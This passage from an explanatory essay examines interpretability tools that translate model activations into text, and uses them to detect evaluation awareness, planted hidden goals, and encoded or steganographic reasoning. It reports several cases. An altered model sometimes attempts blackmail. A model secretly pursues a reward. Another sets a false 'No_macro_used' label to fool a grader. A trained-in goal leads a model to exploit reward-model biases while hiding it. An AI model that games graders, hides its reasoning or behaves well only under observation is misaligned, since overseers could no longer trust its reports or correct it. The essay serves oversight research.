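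The replies in Russian are better evidence, since an ordinary reader of the English message would have had no reason to think of Russian before the vodka came up. Still, a verbalizer copied from a model with faulty training might have the same fixation, and could have described a Russian speaker even if the activations came from a healthy model. Researchers could check by giving the same activations to a verbalizer made from a version of Claude that wasn't trained on the faulty data. This should be feasible, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their verbalizers seem to work well across differently trained versions of a model. Li and colleagues suggest a similar test, using questions that the target and the verbalizer are known to answer differently. If the verbalizer gives the target's answer when it reads the target's activations, that answer can't have come from the verbalizer's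 own knowledge.

The steering experiments don't have this weakness, because the researchers changed the target model's activation and observed the target's own behaviour. The verbalizer is a separate model, so what it has learned about rabbits can't explain why the target started writing about mice.

### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that even if a verbalizer reads the activation accurately, a good reconstruction wouldn't show that the verbalizer's description is true. The description only has to let the reconstructor identify the state. Similarly, police can pick a suspect out of a crowd if a witness remembers the suspect's shirt, even if the witness is wrong about what the suspect did.

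A verbalizer might describe a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and add that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state and may be all the reconstructor needs to rebuild it. The second part is meant to explain what the state does. If the verbalizer had instead written that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would have changed only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction, so a false explanation that changed it very little would score about as well as the true one.

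Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an earlier experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated a feature for Texas before it answered "Austin". When researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played no part in the answer, replacing it would have made no difference, so the experiment could have proved the explanation wrong.

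Šekrst and Geld use Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own data to argue that the reconstruction score doesn't measure truth. They reason that if it did, deleting any false claim from a description would affect the score equally. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but deleting a false claim related to the text did more harm than deleting an unrelated false claim. The score seems to measure how close the words are to the right subject, and true claims tend to be closest. This would also explain why the verbalizer doesn't make fewer false claims as training goes on.

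Besides measuring reconstruction, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the descriptions, and the model's behaviour changed in line with the new wording. Šekrst and Geld argue that this evidence comes from the model's behaviour and does not depend on the reconstruction score. The edit shows that "mouse" picks out a state connected with mice, but it does not establish whether that state is a plan, a belief or a simple tendency to write the word.

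Šekrst and Geld are right about the score. But the reconstructor also turned the edited description into something researchers could add to the model, and they accept that the method makes the necessary check much easier. To test their own example the same way, a researcher could change "soften bad news" to "deliver bad news bluntly", steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions, and see whether its next rejection letter is harsher. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support that part of the description. If the reconstruction changes but the letter stays the same, the explanation is probably wrong.

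The rhyme experiment partly meets this standard. The researchers altered the activation only at the line break, and the effect appeared at the end of the next line, as you would expect if the model had stored its rhyme in advance. The experiment therefore supports both the claim that the state concerns a rabbit and the claim that it is involved in planning.

The criticism is stronger when there is no clear behaviour to test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise treating each description as a hypothesis and confirming it by other means, which works for rhymes and foreign languages. For hidden goals and unspoken suspicions, Šekrst and Geld object, the other means are often missing, and these are the cases that the tool was meant for. They propose three rules for using the descriptions:

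- Researchers should test a sample of the explanatory claims by changing the state and watching the model's behaviour.
- They should report the part of a description that identifies a state separately from the part that explains it, so that readers can see which part the reconstruction score supports.
- They should demand more evidence when a mistake would cost more, and publish how often the verbalizer makes false claims about the text as a minimum estimate of its error rate on claims that nobody can check.

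The first two rules are sensible and take little effort to follow. The estimate in the third is less certain than it sounds. Claims about a model's reasoning are harder to check than claims about a text, but that doesn't prove the verbalizer gets them wrong at least as often.

The 2017 work on neuralese suggests a more direct measure. Andreas and colleagues asked whether a listener who read the translation would form a true belief about the speaker. Researchers could give people a verbalizer's description, ask them to predict what the model will do in a new situation, and compare their predictions with those of people who read only the text. If the first group did better, the descriptions would contain information about the model that people couldn't get from the text.

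### Translation as a safety tool

Anthropic has decided to use translations before these questions are settled. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explains that its interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work, but now concentrates on research that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without a written chain of thought, so monitors that read only the text will miss more.

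Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. The autoencoders can't yet do that job by themselves. Anthropic tries to confirm their findings by independent methods before fully trusting them, and considers the autoencoders too computationally demanding for large-scale monitoring during training. The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens per activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it impractical to cover every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens.

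Some false claims in the translations are acceptable in a monitor if a person investigates each alarm before anyone acts on it. Omissions are harder to catch, because nobody investigates the conversations the monitor doesn't flag.

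## Testing ascriptions of unspoken beliefs and goals

A monitor that reads activations can miss a belief or report one the model doesn't have, and researchers can count these mistakes only where they know the right answer. They usually don't know it for unspoken beliefs and goals, but experiments on Claude models have dealt with this in three ways. Researchers couldn't observe whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test, so they varied how much reason it had to suspect one. In a task about odd and even numbers, they wrote the relevant fact into the prompt and then edited the model's representation of it. They also studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 in which other researchers had planted a goal, so they could mark each reading right or wrong.

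### Whether Claude suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It worries safety researchers because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. In June 2026, Anthropic found significant rates of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5, and the model didn't always put this awareness into words.

To measure Opus 4.6's unspoken awareness of being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and had their verbalizer describe the activation at each one. Another model graded the descriptions, and the researchers counted Opus 4.6 as aware in a transcript if any of the 50 referred to a test. The grader had to count "This is a safety evaluation context" as such a reference, but not "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code," which only describes the task. Two of the researchers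 graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

They first compared seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations with real use, which included customer conversations and Anthropic's own sessions with Claude Code. The measure flagged 2 of 50 Claude Code sessions (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected it was being tested.

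Ten out of 16 sounds more decisive than it is. Two flagged sessions in 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a test that scores just above 5% may not differ from real use at all. Counting a transcript on the strength of one description in 50 also magnifies small errors. If the grader wrongly flags a fraction *e* of descriptions, independently of one another, it will wrongly flag

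1 − (1 − *e*)⁵⁰

of transcripts. An *e* of 0.1% gives 5%, and an *e* of 0.3% gives 14%. The verbalizer may well mention exams more often when the text is an exam question, whatever the model suspects, so the error rate could easily be higher on tests than on programming sessions.

To steer the model, the researchers also took the difference between its activations on a prompt stating that it was in a test and on a matched prompt that didn't, and added or subtracted that difference while the model worked. On all six tests they tried, adding the difference raised the measure and subtracting it lowered the measure. This is the least informative of their checks because it mainly shows that the verbalizer can read what the researchers put in. What they put in may also depend on how they worded the prompts. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found that directions built from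 different framings of being evaluated were much less alike than those built from one framing with different examples.

For the remaining check, Claude made eleven tests more realistic by rewriting their prompts to read like ordinary requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help working out which of four candidates it was. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven tests, though several of the falls were small enough to be noise.

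The measure did worst on the blackmail test, where it found awareness less often than a plain reading of the transcripts did. This was the only test where Opus 4.6 wrote about being tested in more than 5% of transcripts. Sampling explains part of the shortfall. If a response has 4,000 tokens and only 20 carry a recognisable suspicion, a random sample of 50 tokens will include any of those 20 just 22% of the time. But the researchers also checked the tokens right next to the model's written remarks about a test, and the descriptions of those tokens didn't mention a test either. They therefore use the measure only to compare tests or conditions, and a score of 20% doesn't mean that the model's credence that it is being tested is 0.2.

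Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the verbalizer to the easier method of asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Their reasons are that the question might lead the model to a conclusion it hadn't reached at the time, and that a deceptive model could lie.

### Removing the suspicion

None of these checks shows that the suspicion affects what a model does. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a relevant experiment on a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 28 words and word fragments, including "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and "simulation", that the Jacobian lens had found while the model read the blackmail scenario. They then removed the directions for those words from the model's activations and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

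| | Unaltered model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

If the alteration had made no difference and the runs were independent, the chance of all 13 blackmail attempts falling among the altered runs would be about 1 in 10,000. In its written reasoning, the unaltered model typically began by calling the scenario a test of its ethics, while the altered model treated the shutdown as real. The altered model still didn't attempt blackmail in 167 of its 180 runs, mostly because it reasoned that blackmail is wrong, so its good behaviour did not depend only on suspecting a test.

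This is stronger evidence of a belief than anything the verbalizer produced, because a single change affected what the model said, how it reasoned and occasionally what it did. But the words on the list aren't specific to tests. In the same paper, "fictional" also ranked highly when the model was playing a character such as a demon or a poet. Removing it may take away the model's sense that a story is made up, which the model could have without believing that it is being tested.

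The researchers also repeated the three checks on Opus 4.6, scoring activations by how strongly the lens pointed to "fictional" and "simulation". The more realistic prompts lowered this score on all 11 tests, and 12 of the 16 original tests scored above the Claude Code sessions. Since the two methods agree, the first results probably weren't an accident of the verbalizer's wording. But it's still unclear what the activations represent, because both methods would also respond to a sense of artificiality.

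### Recognising a test or recognising its format

Šekrst and Geld argue that Anthropic's checks show only that some state tracks the difference between tests and real use. A state that represented how artificial a prompt seems, or whether it is laid out like a benchmark, would have changed in the same way.

Probes do make this mistake. Researchers often train them on exam questions labelled "test" and chat messages labelled "real use", so format and purpose always change together. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two for a small Llama model. She had another model rewrite real users' requests as exam questions, and used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as tests that look like chat. She trained one probe on the usual two kinds of prompt and another on all four.

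| Prompts | Usual probe: called a test | Probe trained on all four: called a test |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Lines from the dialogue benchmark | 0% | 100% |
| Users' requests in their own words | 0% | 0% |
| Users' requests rewritten as exam questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to recognise exam questions by their template rather than their style. Rewriting the requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect on its output.

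*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) concludes that the broader training recovered a genuine signal of context. But nobody who read one opening line from the dialogue benchmark would suspect a test, so the second probe may instead have learned to recognise where the lines came from. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) controls for format differently, using 16 pairs of prompts that match in style, length and topic and differ only in wording that indicates a test or real use. A probe built from those pairs could still be detecting discussion of tests, much as Anthropic's measure flagged two conversations about designing tests.

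The LessWrong post *no space like j space* distinguishes a shallow impression that a prompt has "eval vibes" from a conclusion that the model has reasoned its way to, and suggests that a realistic setting would prevent only the impression. The rewritten prompts lowered the measure, so it may partly detect such impressions. The result also fits a reasoned conclusion, because removing the most obvious clues would make even a careful reasoner less suspicious.

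### The model that answers 42

In another experiment, a user asks Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, and it answers 42. The model's standing instructions contain a line of code that gives a reward for even numbers. The model always gives an odd number when that line is removed, but almost always gives an even one when it is present, and never mentions the reward.

The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model knew even numbers were rewarded, suspected an alignment test and was still considering both even and odd answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of one token, the closing bracket of the line of code. They steered the model with the average difference from five such edits and repeated the procedure ten times. Odd answers became more common than under steering with a random vector, and every answer was still a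 number.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the descriptions capture a belief about the reward that the model holds before it chooses a number. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice but doubt that this makes it a belief. The edit may work like telling the model in the prompt that even numbers are penalised. A representation of the instructions, or a bias towards one kind of output, would respond to the steering in the same way.

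An edit that merely erased the information about the reward could have the same effect as one that reversed it, because the model gives odd numbers whenever the reward line is missing. Researchers could tell these edits apart by asking for any number instead of an odd one. Suppose the model picks even numbers 95% of the time with the reward line and 40% of the time without it. Erasing the information should lower the figure to about 40%. If the edit makes the model take even numbers to be penalised, the figure should fall well below that.

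The model may believe that even numbers are rewarded without wanting the reward. It could be treating the line of code as a hint that whoever wrote the instructions prefers even numbers. To test this, researchers could add a note saying that the line is a mistake, that it will still reward even numbers, and that the writer wants odd ones. A model that wants the reward would keep answering 42, while one trying to do what the writer wants would switch to an odd number.

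The result is fragile too. The share of even answers changes a lot with the size of the reward, which the paper gives as 0.2 in one place and 1 in another. It also changes with tiny numerical differences in how the computer runs the model, and the experiment doesn't seem to work through Anthropic's public interface. If rounding errors can remove a model's desire for reward, it is hard to call that desire lasting. The model's belief about the reward might be steadier than its choice, since a model almost evenly torn between the user and the reward could know exactly what the reward was and still switch its choice after a small change.

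An automated investigator using the Jacobian lens on this transcript found only weak, ambiguous signs that the model suspected a test. It scored 4.5 out of 10 on the case as a whole, while an investigator using the verbalizer scored 10. But the answer key came from the verbalizer study, so we can't tell from the scores which tool was right.

A less artificial case came up in Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview. In one training task, the model had instructions not to use macros (stored shortcuts in a program), but it used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to true. The verbalizer described this as a trick to mislead a grader. Anyone can see from the code that the label is false, so the verbalizer was needed only for the claim about whom the label was meant to fool.

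### Auditing a planted goal

Samuel Marks and colleagues planted a hidden goal in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, so researchers know what the goal is. It concerns reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. The researchers first trained Haiku on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. They then trained Haiku to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

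Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI agent to investigate this model with various sets of tools. To succeed, the agent had to find the root cause by showing that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented biases, not just list the habits. One of the tools was a sparse autoencoder, the method that found the Golden Gate Bridge component in Claude 3 Sonnet. The table combines these results with those of a separate study that used the Jacobian lens and an older method called the logit lens.

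| Tool | What it found |
|---|---|
| Verbalizer, just before the middle layer | The root cause, in some audits even without access to any training data |
| Verbalizer, two thirds of the way through | Specific biases, but nothing about reward models |
| Sparse autoencoder | Separate habits, such as adding chocolate, but not what connected them |
| Search of the early training documents | The root cause, often almost at once |
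| Jacobian lens | "Reward" and "bias", in answers to all kinds of question |
| Logit lens | Neither word |

The verbalizer sometimes named the Oxford study, although its own training text left out the invented documents. It started as a copy of the planted model, so it may have produced the name from its own memory rather than from the activations. This matters little for testing what the planted model knows, but more for testing whether the model was thinking about reward models while it wrote a recipe. Researchers could give the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5. If it still mentioned the Oxford study, its descriptions would be weak evidence of what was active in the model.

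The audit doesn't measure false alarms either, because the agent was instructed to find the root cause of the model's misalignment, which implied that there was one. A fuller trial would include models without a hidden goal, to show how often an agent with the same tools reports one anyway. The Jacobian-lens study did compare the model with the planted goal to a model without it, and neither "reward" nor "bias" appeared in the second model.

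Finding words that fit a goal does not show that the model has that goal. "Reward" and "bias" appeared even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", which gives the model no bias to exploit. The same study examined another model, which had read invented documents about cheating on programming tasks and learned to cheat in later training. Words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" were already prominent after it had read the documents, before that later training. They became more prominent later, but at first they may have reflected what the model had read rather than what it intended.

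When researchers plant a secret in a model, they can also count how often a tool misses it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examined twelve models trained to hint at a word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. Verbalizers made for the original models named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions, so an auditor who read a single description would probably miss it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) instead used a verbalizer to describe how such a model's activations differed from the original model's. This method recovered the secret word for most of the models tested, but it requires a copy of the model from before it was trained to have the secret.

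### From planted goals to natural behaviour

Success with planted goals may not carry over to behaviour that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested whether interpretability tools help AI agents predict what a model will do when its prompt changes. The agents saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and judged whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. In one example, Gemma 3 misread a short program that picks a random number. It did so in 26 of 30 attempts when the program's inputs were named "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

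Agents predicted no better with verbalizers, sparse autoencoders or models trained to answer questions about activations than by reading the conversation alone. This held for two target models and for agents from three companies. The verbalizer's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that mattered and the behaviour, but they included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference.

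This is consistent with the audit of the planted goal. Any agent could read the names "max" and "min" in the conversation, so a tool had little to add, whereas the fictitious Oxford study appeared nowhere in the planted model's answers. A natural goal that left no trace in the text would be closer to the planted case, but it might also affect the activations less than a goal that researchers had trained in.

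Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar contrast in a small model, Qwen3-8B. The model was usually better at guessing an essay writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself, so the descriptions brought out information that it couldn't otherwise report. The descriptions helped less to explain its mistakes. To test this, a black square marked the right answer to 30 questions and a wrong answer to the next. When the model got that last question wrong, another model had to judge from the description whether the square had misled it. These judgements stopped getting more accurate early in the verbalizer's training, and changes that helped on other tests didn't help here. This fits Šekrst and Geld's distinction between identifying a state and explaining what it does.

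### An experiment to separate belief from its rivals

The competing interpretations remain possible because tests tend to differ from real requests in several ways at once. They look artificial, often mention testing, and call for different answers. An experiment could separate these differences by making the evidence for a test depend on a single digit.

Suppose the taxi agent is a language model, and the company tells it that bookings with numbers ending in 7 come from testers and have no passenger, while all other bookings are real. The agent then receives booking 40817 in some runs and booking 40818 in others. In half of the runs, the company's rule names 8 instead of 7, so neither digit always means a test. Every run mentions testers, and the bookings differ only in their numbers.

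An artificial layout is normally some evidence of a test, so a reasonable agent would take it into account. But once the agent has a rule that it trusts completely, the layout should make no further difference to its credence:

*P*(test | number, layout) = *P*(test | number).

The researchers would then make four changes, one at a time, and record whether each also changes the state that the verbalizer labels as suspicion of a test. The last change involves the agent's reply, which is normally "confirmed" to a test and "on its way" to a real passenger.

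| Change | Belief that it is a test | Sense of artificiality | Instruction to act as if it is a test | Leaning towards one reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The digit makes the booking a test | Changes | Same | Same | Changes |
| The booking arrives as a form, not a chatty message | Same | Changes | Same | Same |
| The company asks it to treat a real booking as a test, for practice | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
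| The company swaps the two replies | Same | Same | Same | Changes |

Each column has a different pattern, so the results could be evidence against any of the four readings. The researchers should decide in advance which descriptions count as suspicion. They should also first check from the agent's replies that it is using the rule. Without that check, a state that didn't respond to the digit might only mean that the agent had ignored the digit.

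If the state followed the pattern for belief, the researchers could edit "test booking" to "real passenger" in the description and steer the agent with the difference between the two versions. A belief should affect several actions at once, so the agent should then send a car, charge a fare and tell the driver that someone is waiting, although the edit mentions none of these.

A similar experiment could test whether a model has a goal or only a set of habits. Researchers could tell the planted Haiku model that reward models now dislike chocolate. If it wants high scores, it should leave chocolate out of its recipes, but if it has only learned a habit, it should keep adding chocolate. Researchers could also check whether it acts on the five biases it read about but never practised, since 47 separate habits wouldn't lead it to do so.

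### What each view concludes

On the behavioural view, the blackmail runs with Sonnet 4.5 matter more than anything the verbalizer found in Opus 4.6. Ascribing a suspicion to the unaltered Sonnet model makes sense of what it writes and of why the altered model sometimes acts differently. If Opus 4.6 would answer a chemistry question the same way whether or not it suspected a test, and would deny any suspicion when asked, then ascribing a suspicion to it captures no pattern in its behaviour. The odd-number case supports ascribing at most a belief about the reward in that one set-up. The planted goal is the easiest to accept, because a single aim accounts for dozens of otherwise unrelated habits, though interpreters would still want to see what the model does when chocolate no longer brings a reward.

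Representationalists can accept an unspoken suspicion that doesn't affect a particular answer, provided that it would guide behaviour elsewhere. The Sonnet and odd-number experiments provide evidence that Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition is met, since changing the state changed what the model did. Their uniformity condition is more doubtful, because the verbalizer detected no suspicion right beside the words in which Opus 4.6 expressed it. In the planted model, the lens and the verbalizer detected a representation of reward-model bias, but a representationalist would also want to see whether removing it stops the model from putting chocolate in recipes.

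People who would withhold the ascription can accept every number and still object, but their conclusions depend on their reasons. The engineer who says "not yet" now has a translation that researchers could check, because auditors used the verbalizer to find a planted goal whose content was already known. Before she trusts it on a production model, she can reasonably ask for the same success on a sample that includes models with no planted goal. Šekrst and Geld would treat the claim that Opus 4.6 was suspicious as a hypothesis until someone runs a test that could refute it, such as the booking experiment. None of these results will persuade someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness. That person can still say that Sonnet 4.5 believed\* it was in a test, and would make the same predictions about what happens when researchers remove that state as someone who says it believed this.

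## Whether unreadable or coded text contains reasoning

Researchers with access to a model can test whether a line like o3's "disclaim disclaim" helped the model reach its answer, without translating it, by changing or deleting the words and running the model again. If the text made no difference to the answer, it isn't the reasoning behind that answer, even if an interpreter can make sense of it.

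### Four things that are easy to confuse

Suppose the taxi agent takes the long road because it wants the higher fare. People might say that it was hiding its reasoning in any of the following cases, which Schulz and colleagues distinguish:

- **Unfaithful chain of thought.** The agent writes that it took the long road because of roadworks.
- **Steganographic messaging.** It writes an ordinary note about the weather that also tells a second agent which road it has already chosen.
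- **Encoded reasoning.** It works out which road pays better in strings such as "B7-K2-K2", without trying to make them look innocent.
- **Steganographic reasoning.** It works out which road pays better, step by step, in a note that appears to be about the weather.

The terms aren't standard. Anthropic, for example, also uses "encoded reasoning" for hidden steps inside ordinary-looking text. Each claim needs its own evidence, whichever terms are used.

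| Claim about the agent | Evidence that would support it | What would still be open |
|---|---|---|
| Its explanation is unfaithful | Changing the fare changes its route but not its explanation | Whether it meant to mislead anyone |
| Its note contains a hidden message | The second agent can tell from the note which road it took, far more often than by guessing | Whether writing the note helped it choose |
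| It reasons in an illegible code | It plans better with the strings than with filler, and altering one string changes its route | What the strings mean |
| It reasons inside innocent text | The weather note passes the same two tests, and stops helping when someone rewords it | What the hidden steps are |

### Removing and altering the text

Weiyan Shi and colleagues measured how much individual steps of written reasoning affect the answers of open reasoning models, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). Between 30% and 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the models' answers to maths questions, and the models did almost as well with half the steps removed.

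Altering a step can show more than deleting it, because the researcher can predict a specific wrong answer. In the birdseed problem, the model adds 31, 31 and 28 to get 90 days. If a researcher changes the 90 to 80 and the model answers 80 cups, it took the number from the text. If it still answers 90, it either computed the total without the text or corrected the mistake. An answer of 14 would suggest that the change only disrupted the model's processing.

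These tests can lower a model's accuracy by confusing it. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (Roger, 2025) describes an exploratory experiment in which asking a model to divide its thoughts into labelled blocks lowered its accuracy on maths problems by 7%, although nobody had changed its words. So a fall in accuracy after an unusual edit doesn't prove that the edit destroyed any reasoning.

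### Why researchers need filler

A text can also help a model without containing reasoning, because the model keeps calculating while it processes irrelevant words. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 leading models on multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting the variables in a piece of code. The models had to answer without writing out any steps, either straight after the question or after a fixed sequence such as a list of animals or the digits of pi. The sequence was the same for every question, so it couldn't contain reasoning about a particular one, but it still raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points.

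The benefit varied widely. In Qwen3-235B, every kind of filler improved variable counting, but none improved nested arithmetic. On multiplication, the fillers that helped most when the prompt included ten worked examples did the most harm when it included none. In a larger Qwen model, lists of animals or fruits reduced multiplication accuracy from about 91% to almost zero, apparently because the model stopped giving short answers.

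Researchers who compare an unreadable text with one badly chosen filler could find a large benefit that has nothing to do with reasoning. They should try several fillers of the same length. They could also use unreadable text that the same model wrote for a different question, which has the right style but the wrong content. This text might mislead the model, so it shouldn't be the only control.

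Filler can't replace every kind of written reasoning. A model with 96 layers can do at most 96 layers of processing in a row before it produces a token. Filler lets it do more calculations side by side, but their results never go back to the first layer. If the model writes an intermediate result down, the result becomes part of the input and can pass through all 96 layers again. With *k* written results, the longest possible sequence is

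96 × (*k* + 1)

layers, or 1,056 for ten results. The best test problems are therefore ones in which each step depends on the one before.

Schulz and colleagues use a shell game for this reason. A ball starts under one of five cups, the cups move around, and the model has to say where the ball ends up. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is right, a model with a fixed number of layers can follow only a limited number of moves without writing anything down, so a model that keeps finding the ball as the games get longer must at some point be using its own text. By contrast, a model can calculate a running total from many numbers at once, so a correct total is little evidence of whether it used what it wrote.

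### Seven points that shrink to one

The following invented results come from a model that answers 1,000 questions under each of four conditions.

| Text before the answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Meaningless filler of equal length | 46% |
| The model's unreadable text | 47% |
| Readable reasoning | 80% |

The unreadable text adds seven points compared with no text, which sounds like evidence of hidden reasoning. But meaningless filler adds six. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the standard error of the remaining one-point difference is

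√(0.46 × 0.54 / 1,000 + 0.47 × 0.53 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −3.4 to +5.4 points, so the unreadable text could easily be no better than filler, or slightly worse. The researchers would need about 20,000 questions in each condition before a one-point difference was twice its standard error.

Readable reasoning adds 34 points over filler, so this model can use text to work things out. The unreadable text adds less than a sixth as much, even at the top of the confidence interval.

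These figures don't support the claim that the unreadable text contains hidden reasoning about the question. The evidence would be much stronger if the model had scored 75% with the unreadable text, and had fallen to 46% when the researchers swapped that text between questions. The figures also don't prove that the text is empty. The model might use it to reason badly, or to reason about something other than the question, such as who will read the answer. The text might also help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones, which an average wouldn't show.

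### Rewording the text

Steganographic reasoning needs a further test because the text can be readable and still hide a code. Researchers paraphrase the text, which keeps its surface meaning but probably removes any hidden code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did much the same with their verbalizer's descriptions. If the paraphrased text no longer helps the model, the original may have conveyed more than its surface meaning.

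Roger took 10,000 pieces of reasoning that an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written while reaching correct answers in maths, and had another Claude model paraphrase them. He then trained one copy of the underlying base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. The two did about equally well on a standard set of maths problems. A copy trained to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering did badly, so the reasoning did more than give the model room to calculate.

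In 2026 Anthropic repeated the test on Claude Mythos Preview with 9,000 maths transcripts, and the two copies again performed very similarly. Anthropic concluded that people can probably understand most of the information the model uses in its written maths. This is good evidence about maths, but a model might write differently in other kinds of work.

A drop in accuracy would have been harder to interpret, because paraphrasing or otherwise damaging a text can produce a style that the base model finds difficult to learn. When Roger deleted words at random before training a weaker model, deleting 5% of the words lowered its accuracy slightly and deleting 20% lowered it a lot. Accuracy fell just as much with the paraphrased reasoning as with the original. Without that comparison, the drop might have looked like the result of breaking a code.

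The paraphrase test doesn't work on "disclaim disclaim" because the text has no surface meaning for a paraphraser to preserve. The test also can't detect reasoning that a model leaves out. In a separate exercise, Anthropic told Mythos Preview to carry out a second task without attracting attention while it worked on the first. The model succeeded only about 4–5% of the time, but even without a code, its written reasoning tended to stay on the first task and not mention the second.

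### Readable reasoning that leaves out a cause

Researchers usually measure this kind of omission by planting a hint. In the version that *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes, a model first answers a multiple-choice question unaided. The researchers then ask it again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a different option, which they picked at random. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and they check whether the model's chain of thought mentions the hint. Some hints are more dubious, such as one in which, The Decoder reports, Anthropic told the model it had unauthorised access to the system and then gave it an answer.

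*Lie to Me* (2026) reports that in earlier tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Its own tests covered 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. Over 41,832 runs, the models' rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, so a single figure for "reasoning models" would be of little use.

The results also depend on which text the researchers read. According to a keyword count cited in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), models acknowledged the hint in 87.5% of their thinking text, compared with 28.6% of their final answers. A user who sees only the answers will miss most of the acknowledgements. But a keyword count is a crude measure, because a model can mention the professor without the professor's opinion influencing its reasoning.

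*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. A student might hear that a friend chose C, look for an argument for C, and find one that convinces her. Her written argument is then a real reason for her answer, although it doesn't explain why she considered C first. Researchers could test whether a model's argument is a real reason or an excuse by introducing an error into it. If the model then no longer chooses C, the argument was contributing to its choice.

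A model that doesn't mention a hint is not necessarily keeping a secret, because it may not represent the fact that the hint influenced it. Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos 5 comes closer to showing this kind of representation. During training on some programming tasks, a version of the model often seemed to be aware that something would grade its work, but it almost never wrote this down. Anthropic found the awareness mainly through verbalizer descriptions, and probes gave similar results. Most of the descriptions mentioned only that a grader existed, but some suggested that the model was choosing its actions to please one. When the researchers steered the model away from this awareness, some of its habits of style and presentation became less common, so the awareness was one cause of how the model wrote.

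### A card puzzle and a scoreboard

Anthropic also reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from Mythos 5's training and found illegible reasoning in a few kinds of task. After working for a long time, the model started using invented jargon, strange punctuation and emojis. It typically returned to more normal prose shortly before it used a tool or replied to a person. The worst cases came from a card puzzle, where the model called the jack of diamonds "THE-NEW-CANCER", added rows of skulls and at one point wrote "AAAAAAAAAAAARGH".

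Much of this looks like shorthand for a plan. "2♣→cell" is probably a move into one of the puzzle's holding spaces, and "FULL" after a list of three cards probably means that no space is left. Researchers could test these guesses by using them to predict the model's moves in transcripts they hadn't read. They could also delete a card from a list marked "FULL". If the model then put another card in the free space, that would be evidence of encoded reasoning. The return to normal prose isn't evidence of concealment, since people also write rough notes for themselves before writing a tidy letter.

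Familiar words can be harder to interpret than text that looks strange. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied o3 during its training. Over time, the model used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" more often, and increasingly used them for whatever might be monitoring or scoring it. The researchers needed extensive manual review to spot these words, whereas "disclaim" and "illusions" are conspicuous. An interpreter who gave "scoreboard" its dictionary meaning could miss a belief about being monitored, while one who applied the later meaning to an early transcript could ascribe that belief to a model that didn't have it.

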